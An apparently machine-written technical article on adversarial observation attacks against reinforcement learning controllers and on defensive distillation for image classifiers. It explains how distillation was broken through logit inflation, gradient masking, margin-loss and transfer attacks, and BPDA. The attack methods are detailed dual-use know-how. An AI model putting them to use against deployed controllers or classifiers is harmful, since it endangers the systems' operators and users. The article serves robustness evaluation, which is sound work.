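# Defensive distillation and other smoothing defences for reinforcement learning controllers under adaptive attack

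## Attacks on what a learned controller observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A program that learns in this way to run a machine or a simulation, such as a robot, a battery or a video-game character, is called a learned controller, and today it is usually a neural network. A change in a neural network's input too small for a person to notice can completely alter its output. Smoothing defences try to prevent this by making the output vary less when the input varies a little. The best known of them, defensive distillation, was developed for image classification and appeared strong until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it in 2016 with attacks designed specifically against it. Researchers have since proposed smoothing defences for learned controllers, but it is hard to tell whether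 these have removed the misleading inputs or only made them harder for the usual search methods to find.

### One controller, with and without an attacker

Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* is a standard small example. A simulated cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller has to keep the pole upright. At each step it reads four numbers (the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole) and outputs a force on the cart between −3 and 3 newtons. The function that maps the readings to the force is the policy. Each step on which the pole stays within 0.2 radians of vertical, about 11 degrees, earns a reward of 1. An episode, or run of the task, ends when the pole tips further than that or after 1000 steps, so the total reward is the number of steps the pole stays within that limit.

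Theorists mostly work with a discounted total instead. They multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the expected discounted total from s onward. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a pendulum controller's discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, however long the pole stays up.

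An observation attack alters only the four readings the policy receives, not the cart, the pole or the reward rule. If the true state is s, the policy receives s + δ and picks the force that would suit s + δ; the cart then moves from s under that force. A perturbation budget ε limits the attacker to changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a pendulum controller that scored the full 1000, then let an attacker shift each normalised reading by up to 0.3. The strongest of their five attacks cut the total to 92. The loss looks much smaller when rewards are discounted, because 92 steps are then worth about 60 of the possible 100. Experiments usually report the undiscounted total, while theorems usually concern the discounted one, so comparing their figures requires some care.

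Part of the damage comes from errors accumulating over an episode. A push in the wrong direction leaves the pole leaning, with less room for the next error, whereas a misclassified image has no effect on the next image. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this accumulation as the main difference from supervised learning.

How much a budget of ε lets an attacker change depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change in each input. The ℓ2 norm caps the overall length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm caps the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker may concentrate the whole change on a few inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), one of the first studies of such attacks, used policies for Atari video games whose input is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. An attacker who changes every number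 by ε produces a δ of ℓ2 length 168ε. For image inputs, the same ε therefore restricts the attacker far more under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. The difference is smaller for the pendulum's four readings, where changing each by ε gives an ℓ2 length of only 2ε.

Huang and colleagues tested four games and three training algorithms, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and found that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Converting the frames to ordinary 8-bit images erases a change that small. The result is striking evidence of how sensitive the policies were, but an attacker would need access to the pixel values after the camera had produced them, because a physical change to the scene, such as paint on the road, would not work at that size.

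### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual formal description of a control task is a Markov decision process (S, A, R, p, γ): a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a, s′), a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the discount factor. A policy π gives a probability π(a | s) to each action. Zhang and colleagues add one element, a set B(s) of the false observations an attacker may substitute for s, and call the resulting tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ) a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In their experiments

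B(s) = { ŝ : ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The attacker is a function ν that picks some ν(s) in B(s) for every state. The policy draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), and the environment moves on according to p(· | s, a). For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest such attacker satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ].

The false observation ŝ appears only in the policy. Everything else in the formula depends on the true state, and in this sense the attack leaves the system untouched. The minimum also includes future value through Ṽ(s′), so the best attacker may accept a harmless action now to steer towards a state where it can do more damage.

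For a fixed policy, finding the attacker that most reduces the victim's reward is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Learned attackers use this equivalence by training a second network to solve that problem. Finding the best policy against such an attacker is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues prove that one may not exist, because sometimes a policy can do better from one state only by doing worse from another.

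*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses this model, in which the attacker knows the true state and the defender does not. It explicitly excludes "semantic" attacks that take the observation outside the ε-ball. Any result proved or measured within a perturbation budget likewise does not cover attacks that exceed it.

### Finding the perturbation

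The simplest practical attack takes one step along the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it for image classifiers as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₛ J(θ, s, y) ).

Here θ is the network's weights and J is a loss that measures how far its output is from a label y. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which changing each input raises the loss, and the attack moves every input the full distance ε in that direction. If the network were linear, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the action the policy already preferred as y, assuming that a trained policy mostly chooses well.

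Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard,

sᵏ⁺¹ = Π( sᵏ + η · sign( ∇ₛ J(θ, sᵏ, y) ) ),

where η is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of B(s) whenever a step has left it. With ten such steps and a budget of 1/255 per pixel, Zhang and colleagues took an undefended policy for the game Pong from 21, the highest possible score, to −21, the lowest.

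Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached were nearly all alike. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their evidence is good for the networks they examined, but it does not carry over to networks whose gradients are misleading. Nor does a high loss guarantee a strong attack on a policy, because the loss concerns one action while the attacker cares about the whole episode. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an undefended policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earned about 3168 without an attack. With the same budget for each attack, it earned 2915 under random noise, 1799 when the attacker followed value estimates left over from training, and 779 when the attacker first learned fresh value estimates for the finished policy. The reward measured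 under an attack is therefore only an upper limit on what the policy would earn against the worst attacker.

These attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may have only the network's outputs, or less. Such an attacker can use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a substitute network and applying it to the victim. Huang and colleagues tried substitutes trained by the same algorithm from a different random start, and substitutes trained by a different algorithm. The perturbations weakened as the attacker knew less, but even the second kind of substitute lowered the score substantially in most games. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that needs even less access.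 The attacker works from recordings of safe behaviour, without querying the victim while building its model or searching for perturbations.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Writers on this subject use "adaptive" in two different senses. In work on classifiers, an adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a known defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use the term this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They broke thirteen published defences whose proposers had already attempted adaptive evaluations, and concluded that such attacks must be fitted by hand to each defence.

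In reinforcement learning, "adaptive" can also describe how an attacker responds to events over time. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) consider an attacker that may choose each perturbation based on all the earlier states, observations and actions in the episode. "Time-adaptive" is a clearer name for this property, which is independent of whether the attack is tailored to the defence. For example, an attacker in Pong that waits until the ball nears the paddle is time-adaptive, but may know nothing about the defence. An attacker that rewrites the PGD loss to suit a particular defence, then applies it afresh at every step, is tailored to the defence but not time-adaptive.

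How much memory is worth depends on the budget. Suppose the policy reacts only to its current observation, and the attacker sees the true state and receives a fresh ε at every step. Then memory gains the attacker nothing, since the attacker's task is an ordinary Markov decision process and some optimal solution to it looks only at the present state. Kumar and colleagues instead set one budget B for the whole episode,

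√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ B,

and leave the attacker free to divide it among the steps. Now it matters how much remains. The two kinds of budget are also far apart in size: an attacker who may spend ε in ℓ2 norm at every one of 1000 steps uses a total of about 32ε, so a defence that holds for B = ε has faced a much more limited opponent.

### Why smoothness ought to help a controller

If a small change in the observation can produce only a small change in the action, it is natural to expect that an attacker with a small budget can do little harm. Zhang and colleagues turn this expectation into a theorem. They measure the change in the policy's output by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For every state, the theorem gives

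V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · D, with α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max,

where D is the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all states s and all permitted ŝ, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and applies a result from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which limits the difference in return between any two policies by how much their action probabilities differ. The 1 in the bracket covers the cost of choosing different actions in the states the original policy would visit. The other term, which is far larger, covers the cost of drifting into different states.

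With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9900 and α is 19,802. But the most anyone can lose is 100. The bound therefore says something only when D is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005: in no state may any permitted perturbation move more than half a percentage point of probability from some actions to others. (The first term in Achiam and colleagues carries a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), which the later proof omits. Restoring it gives α = 2R_max/(1 − γ)² = 20,000, and the threshold stays where it was.)

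The bound's severity is partly justified. A policy that an attacker can push into the wrong action on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps, and in some tasks one mistake is enough. In many others, such as balancing a pole, the controller can recover, and the bound greatly overstates the harm. The theorem gives even less guidance for a deterministic policy, because D is 0 if no permitted perturbation changes the action in any state and 1 otherwise. It seems fair to read the result as a reason to pursue smoothness, but not as a measure of how much protection a given amount of smoothness provides.

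Smoothness can also reduce reward. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the attacker may show any state in place of any other. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every state without an attacker and 0 with one. A policy that ignores its observation and chooses each action with equal probability is perfectly smooth, with D = 0. Its value is 50 with or without an attacker, because it doesn't use the information that the attacker could corrupt.

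### Gradient masking and the routes to smoothness

The theorem concerns the largest change anywhere in B(s), whereas a gradient describes the slope at a single point. A network can be almost flat at s and change steeply a short distance away. FGSM then finds no useful direction, even though a harmful observation lies well within the budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and noted that such models often remain vulnerable to perturbations computed on a smoother substitute. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) similarly defines it as a condition in which harmful inputs still exist but gradients no longer help to find them. The problem has been common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference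 and circumvented seven with attacks designed for such gradients.

Policies can mask their gradients unintentionally. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its output stays constant until the choice flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues got around this by passing the estimates through softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, only to compute the attack. They left the policy itself unchanged, and it proved more vulnerable than the policies from the other two algorithms they tested.

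Designers have tried to obtain smoothness in three main ways, which differ in how directly they address D. Defensive distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's full set of probabilities (soft targets) instead of only its top choice. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that this should give smoother boundaries between classes. However, the procedure does not constrain the student's output between the training inputs. A sensitivity penalty addresses D more directly by adding an estimate of the largest change in the policy's output within B(s) to the training loss. But estimating that maximum is the same problem as attacking the policy, and a weak search during training can produce a small penalty for a policy that is not smooth.

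Randomized smoothing, or averaging over noise, makes the policy smooth by construction. Kumar and colleagues add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. Shifting the observation by δ then changes the action probabilities by a total variation distance of at most about 0.4‖δ‖/σ, whatever the network. This bound is below 0.005 only for shifts smaller than about σ/80, so it is hardly a useful guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the total reward of the episode instead of relying on this per-step bound.

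## Defensive distillation of image classifiers and how it was broken

Distillation began as a way to make neural networks smaller. A device with little computing power, such as a phone, can run a small student network that is almost as accurate as the large teacher network. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned the method into a defence. They wanted to make the network harder to fool rather than smaller, so they gave the student the same architecture as the teacher.

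### The procedure

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities:

F_i(x) = exp( z_i(x)/T ) / Σ_l exp( z_l(x)/T ).

The temperature T is normally 1, and higher values even out the probabilities without changing which class is most probable. For example, a network with three classes and logits (5, 1, 0) gives probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 at T = 1, but 0.343, 0.330 and 0.327 at T = 100.

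Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the labelled images, with its softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher over the same images, still at T, and record all its probabilities for each one. These soft targets replace the original labels.
3. Train the student on the soft targets, also at T.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and put it to use.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft targets to help because they record how classes resemble one another. For a badly written 7, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. The ordinary label records only the 7, and training on it pushes the network towards certainty about an ambiguous image. A student trained on the softer version should fit individual images less tightly and behave more predictably around them. But they acknowledge that a perfectly trained student would reproduce the teacher's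 probabilities exactly and be no harder to fool than the teacher, so any benefit has to come from imperfect training.

Their other argument concerns the temperature itself. Differentiating the softmax formula shows how much the probability of class i changes with one input x_j, such as the brightness of a pixel:

∂F_i/∂x_j = (F_i / T) · ( ∂z_i/∂x_j − Σ_l F_l · ∂z_l/∂x_j ).

If the logits are held fixed, a high T makes all these derivatives small. But the student runs at T = 1, where dividing by T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues supposed that training had stored the lower sensitivity in the student's weights, which stay the same when the temperature is later changed. They presented this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

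### The first results

The experiments used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Papernot and colleagues attacked the networks with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had helped to develop. JSMA is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. It uses derivatives like the one above to find the pixels that most favour the target class over the others, sets them to an extreme value, and repeats. An attempt failed if the network still did not assign the target class after 112 changes. This limit is in the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many inputs change, regardless of how much. They attacked each network 900 times, trying all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images.

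| Training temperature | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence barely reduced accuracy. At T = 20, the MNIST student classified 99.05% of unaltered test images correctly, against 99.51% for an ordinary network, and the CIFAR-10 student was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one. Distillation at T = 1 made little difference to the attack, so the defence's effect evidently depended on the temperature.

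Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that the attack relies on. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother, with gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. But their software used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which begin to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent anything between zero and about 10⁻⁴⁵. With hindsight, gradients this small seem to reflect the limits of the arithmetic more than the distance to the nearest misleading image.

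They did consider an attacker who knew about the defence, but wrote that "it is not clear how he could exploit this".

### What training at a high temperature does to the logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained this within a year in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training, the loss depends on the logits z only through z/T. A network can therefore reach the same low loss at T = 100 as at T = 1 by making its logits 100 times larger, and this is roughly what happens. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The logits stay this large when the temperature is set back to 1.

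If distillation turned the earlier logits (5, 1, 0) into (500, 100, 0), the second class would have a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, at T = 1, and the third about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic both would become exactly 0, and the first would become exactly 1.

The gradient of the usual training loss also disappears. This loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to a class's logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. For the original logits the derivatives are about (−0.024, 0.018, 0.007), so an attacker can increase the loss by lowering the first logit and raising the other two. For the inflated logits the computed derivatives are (0, 0, 0).

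Dividing the inflated logits by 100 before applying softmax restores the original probabilities. It also restores the gradient with respect to the image, because the division cancels the hundredfold growth in the logits' sensitivity to each pixel. An attacker with access to the weights can do this division in a copy of the network.

Inflating the logits doesn't move the misleading images any further from the original. Suppose shifting an image by a distance δ in some direction narrows the gap between the first two logits from 4 to 4 − 20δ. The classification flips when the gap reaches zero, at δ = 0.2. If every logit is 100 times larger, the gap is 400 − 2000δ, which still reaches zero at δ = 0.2.

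The two networks' outputs differ in how they approach the crossing. Leaving the third class aside, the original network gives the second class a probability of 0.018 at the start and 0.45 at δ = 0.19. The inflated network gives it only 0.000000002 at δ = 0.19, and the whole rise takes place in the last 0.01 before the crossing. At the crossing, the probability rises 100 times as steeply as in the original network. In this idealised case, a defence meant to smooth the output has made it very steep at the crossing and nearly flat on both sides. The same arithmetic applies to any network that ends in a softmax, including many policies.

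### The first break

JSMA can use the derivatives of either the logits or the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had attacked their distilled networks using the derivatives of the probabilities, which are the ones that vanish.

JSMA still fails when it uses the logits instead. It compares the rise in the target's logit with the combined change in all the other logits, and it gives every logit equal weight. Changing a pixel might raise the target's logit from 10 to 20 while raising that of a very unlikely class from −40 to −20. The second change has no practical effect on the classification, but it would make JSMA reject the pixel. JSMA has this flaw on ordinary networks too, but the larger logits of a distilled network magnify it.

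Carlini and Wagner's repair was small. They divided the logits by T, applied softmax, and differentiated the resulting probabilities F̂. They then chose one pixel p at a time, in place of JSMA's pairs, by maximising

2 · ∂F̂_t/∂x_p − Σ_j ∂F̂_j/∂x_p,

where t is the target class. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the sum on the right is zero, and the rule amounts to picking the pixel that most increases the target's probability.

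Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed about 36 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had designed their changes with distilled networks in mind, so the results do not show that distillation makes a network easier to fool. But the drop in the original attack's success rate, from 95.89% to 0.45% with distillation, was clearly due to a weakness in JSMA. Carlini and Wagner urged designers to find out why an attack fails before trusting a defence that stops it.

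### Three stronger attacks

One repaired attack leaves open how much perturbation a distilled network can really withstand. Later in 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, addressed this by searching for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where the first term keeps the change small and the second rewards progress towards the target. For f they settled on a margin loss:

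f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

This is how far the target class's logit falls below the largest other logit. It is positive while the attack is failing and reaches zero when the two logits are equal. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants the target to have. With κ = 20, the loss keeps decreasing until the target leads by 20. For the inflated logits (500, 100, 0) and the second class as target, f is 400, and its derivatives with respect to the logits are (1, −1, 0). The large logits don't saturate the loss because it is computed without softmax.

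Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on an ordinary MNIST network, and the choice mattered a great deal even without a defence. In one comparison with randomly chosen targets, the attack succeeded every time using the margin between logits, but only 44% of the time using the same margin between probabilities. The probabilities hardly change near an unaltered image, so the search needs a very large c to start. That c is then far too large, and the search moves towards the target without distance constraining it.

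The remaining machinery is mostly about making the search reliable:

- A binary search finds a suitable c for each image, which also takes care of any difference in the scale of the logits.
- Each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, so the attack writes the altered pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which may take any value.
- Several random starting points near the image reduce the risk of getting stuck.
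- At the end, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels of a real image file and checks that the result still works.

The ℓ0 attack repeats this ℓ2 search, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributed least, until changing only the remaining pixels no longer fools the classifier. For the ℓ∞ norm a direct search works badly, because the norm depends only on the largest change and the search swings back and forth between pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success.

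All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, against both ordinary networks and networks distilled at T = 100. The distances below are averages for randomly chosen target classes.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed (ℓ0) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed (ℓ0) | 13 | 15 |
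| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST but somewhat too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances both rose by about 80%. The distances would not have changed if distillation only multiplied the logits. The gain is still of little practical use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an ℓ2 distance of 0.60 is equivalent to changing each by less than 3 levels out of 255, compared with about 1.5 for the ordinary network. Both changes are invisible, and the nearest misleading images may be closer still.

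The temperature experiment is the clearest evidence that the original results were misleading. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with JSMA and the ℓ2 attack. JSMA's success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. The average distance between the original images and the ℓ2 attack's adversarial examples had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

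The margin loss still grows with the logits, so their scale can disrupt an attack that doesn't search over c. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) removes this dependence by dividing the margin between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has the largest logit, the ratio is 4/5 for both (5, 1, 0) and (500, 100, 0). Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant or adding a constant to them changes neither this loss nor the network's decision.

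### Attacks computed on another network

Transfer attacks don't use the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner argued that a useful defence must stop these attacks, because otherwise an attacker can always craft adversarial examples on a network that is easier to attack and use them against the defended one.

The transfer test varied κ, the margin by which an altered image had to fool the first network, because an image that barely fools one network may fail on the next. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation apparently made some difference here too, but an attacker could overcome it by using a wider margin.

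This attack requires an ordinary network trained on similar data. The transfer attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* requires less, because the attacker trains a substitute network on the labels the victim returns for images the attacker sends. The victims included MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, failed when the attacker computed it directly on these networks, but succeeded at every temperature when the attacker computed it on the substitute. An attacker who knew less about the victim therefore did better than one with full knowledge who used it naively. This is a strong sign of gradient masking, since full access to a network should never make it harder to attack.

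### The fast gradient sign results

Days after the first break, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported new results in the defence's favour. Papernot and McDaniel attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images with FGSM, allowing each pixel to change by 0.3. The attack fooled an ordinary network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time. They did not discuss Carlini and Wagner's attack or try dividing the logits by T, so the experiment could not distinguish a robust network from one with vanished gradients.

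Carlini and Wagner did try the division with FGSM, and the attack still failed. They wrote that they were unable to explain it.

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that the images FGSM produced from a network distilled at T = 50 were usually identical to the originals, both on MNIST and on a similar collection of printed letters, because the gradient and therefore its sign were zero. Perturbations computed on other networks fooled the distilled network at least as often as they fooled an undefended one. So did a targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

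Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explained why the target matters. With the inflated logits (500, 100, 0), the loss for the correct class has derivatives of zero, as before. But if the attacker treats the second class as correct, the "probability minus 1" rule gives (1, −1, 0), the same strong gradient that the margin loss provides. A simple targeted attack can thus recover Carlini and Wagner's main advantage while keeping the softmax, provided that the software computes the loss directly from the logits. If it first rounds the target's probability to 0 and then takes the logarithm, the gradient is lost again.

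To test this, Katzir and Elovici trained a network to tell just two digits apart and distilled it at T = 30. With only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal, because an image that is no longer assigned to the correct class must be assigned to the other. Yet untargeted FGSM mostly failed, while targeted FGSM succeeded. Misleading images therefore existed, and whether FGSM found them depended on the loss it used.

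Katzir and Elovici's proof concerns only the gradient of one loss at temperature 1, so it is surprising that they describe distillation as proven to be highly effective against untargeted attacks. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack on each wrong class and keep the best result.

The account also leaves part of Carlini and Wagner's puzzle unexplained. Dividing the logits by T should restore the untargeted gradient too, so if the distilled network differed from an ordinary one only in having larger logits, FGSM would then work equally well on both. Distillation may also change the network's decision boundaries enough to stop a single large step, but not a search made of many small ones. This would fit the longer distances on CIFAR-10 and the higher κ needed for transfer. FGSM is also a weak attack. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on an ordinary MNIST network,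 it reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time, however large a step they allowed. They published no success rates for FGSM with divided logits, so it is hard to know how large the unexplained effect is.

### High temperature without a teacher

If inflated logits caused the apparent robustness, the teacher should be unnecessary. Katzir and Elovici tested this by training a single network on the original labels at a high temperature and then running it at temperature 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched the fully distilled network in accuracy and resistance to attack. The teacher adds little because it inflates its own logits during training, which makes its soft targets much less soft than the temperature suggests.

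The result casts doubt on an earlier experiment in which Papernot and colleagues trained a network on labels softened by a fixed rule, with 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal share for every other. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, and they concluded that distillation worked because it passed on the teacher's knowledge of which classes resemble each other. But training on labels softened by a fixed rule does not push a network's logits to become large. If the network was trained at the ordinary temperature, as seems likely, the difference in logit scale explains the result just as well.

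The same pattern has since reappeared in work on temperature scaling. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained image classifiers at various temperatures, without a teacher, and reported as a new finding that high temperatures improved robustness. They evaluated every network at temperature 1 with two attacks, each limited to a change of 8/255 per pixel. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the percentages of images still classified correctly were as follows:

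| Training temperature | No attack | Untargeted PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Training a network at temperature 100 and then running it at temperature 1 makes its gradients vanish. Xuan and colleagues reasoned instead that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. The accuracy under attack was 94.29%, less than one point below the accuracy without an attack, which should itself have aroused suspicion.

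The last column is more informative, but it also needs careful reading. At temperature 1, PGD fooled the network on every image while the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 19%, so this version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was evidently not very strong. The true accuracy of the network trained at temperature 100 can be no higher than 37% and may be far lower. Dividing the logits by 100 and running PGD again would test this and take little compute.

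### The revised defence

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence by transfer and by optimisation, and attributed its failure against optimisation attacks to gradient masking. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

The teacher's role changes as well. It processes each training image 20 times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time, and the variation in its logits serves as a measure of uncertainty, σ(x). The student has an additional "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. Its training label for an image x gives this class the probability

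α · σ(x) / σ_max,

where σ_max is the largest uncertainty in the training set and α is 0.9. The correct class receives the rest. The idea is that the student will learn to reject inputs unlike those it was trained on. An extra term in the loss penalises small margins between the correct class and its rivals, to guard against very small perturbations.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revised defence on MNIST with a variant of FGSM that omits the sign function, JSMA, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. These attacks fooled an undefended network on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images respectively. The new student either classified correctly or rejected a large share of the images from the first two attacks when the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was below 4. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the student wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of them.

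They also repeated the test that had revealed the original defence's weakness, computing perturbations on substitute networks with and without the revised defence. These perturbations worked about as well against the student as ones computed on it directly, which is reasonable evidence that the revised defence no longer depends on masked gradients.

"Extending Defensive Distillation" provides limited evidence of robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded when its confidence parameter κ was between 2 and 2.5, and an attacker can choose κ. The attacks avoided the outlier class as a target but were otherwise standard, so none was designed around how the new student model rejects images. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary, and it covered only handwritten digits.

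## How a defence should be tested

Defensive distillation was an early example of a defence that stopped the standard attacks but failed against modified ones. Many later defences for image classifiers failed in the same way. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had overturned more than thirty peer-reviewed defences. The methods used to break these defences gradually became the standard test for new ones.

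### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's name for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, although the proposers had argued that their defences held against attackers with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

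- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some step of the computation, such as rounding, has no useful derivative, or because of numerical errors. The zeros that a distilled network produces in 32-bit arithmetic seem to belong here.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices while it is in use.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink or grow out of control in very deep computations, for example when a defence runs a network many times in a loop before classifying the image.

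For shattered gradients, the remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence passes the image x through a function g, which rounds or compresses it, before the classifier f sees it. The attacker runs the defended network unchanged, but puts a smooth substitute in place of g when computing the gradient. If g leaves images nearly as they were, the substitute can simply return its input, which gives

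∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step of the attack then goes in a slightly wrong direction, but the gradient is still accurate enough to find a misleading image over many steps.

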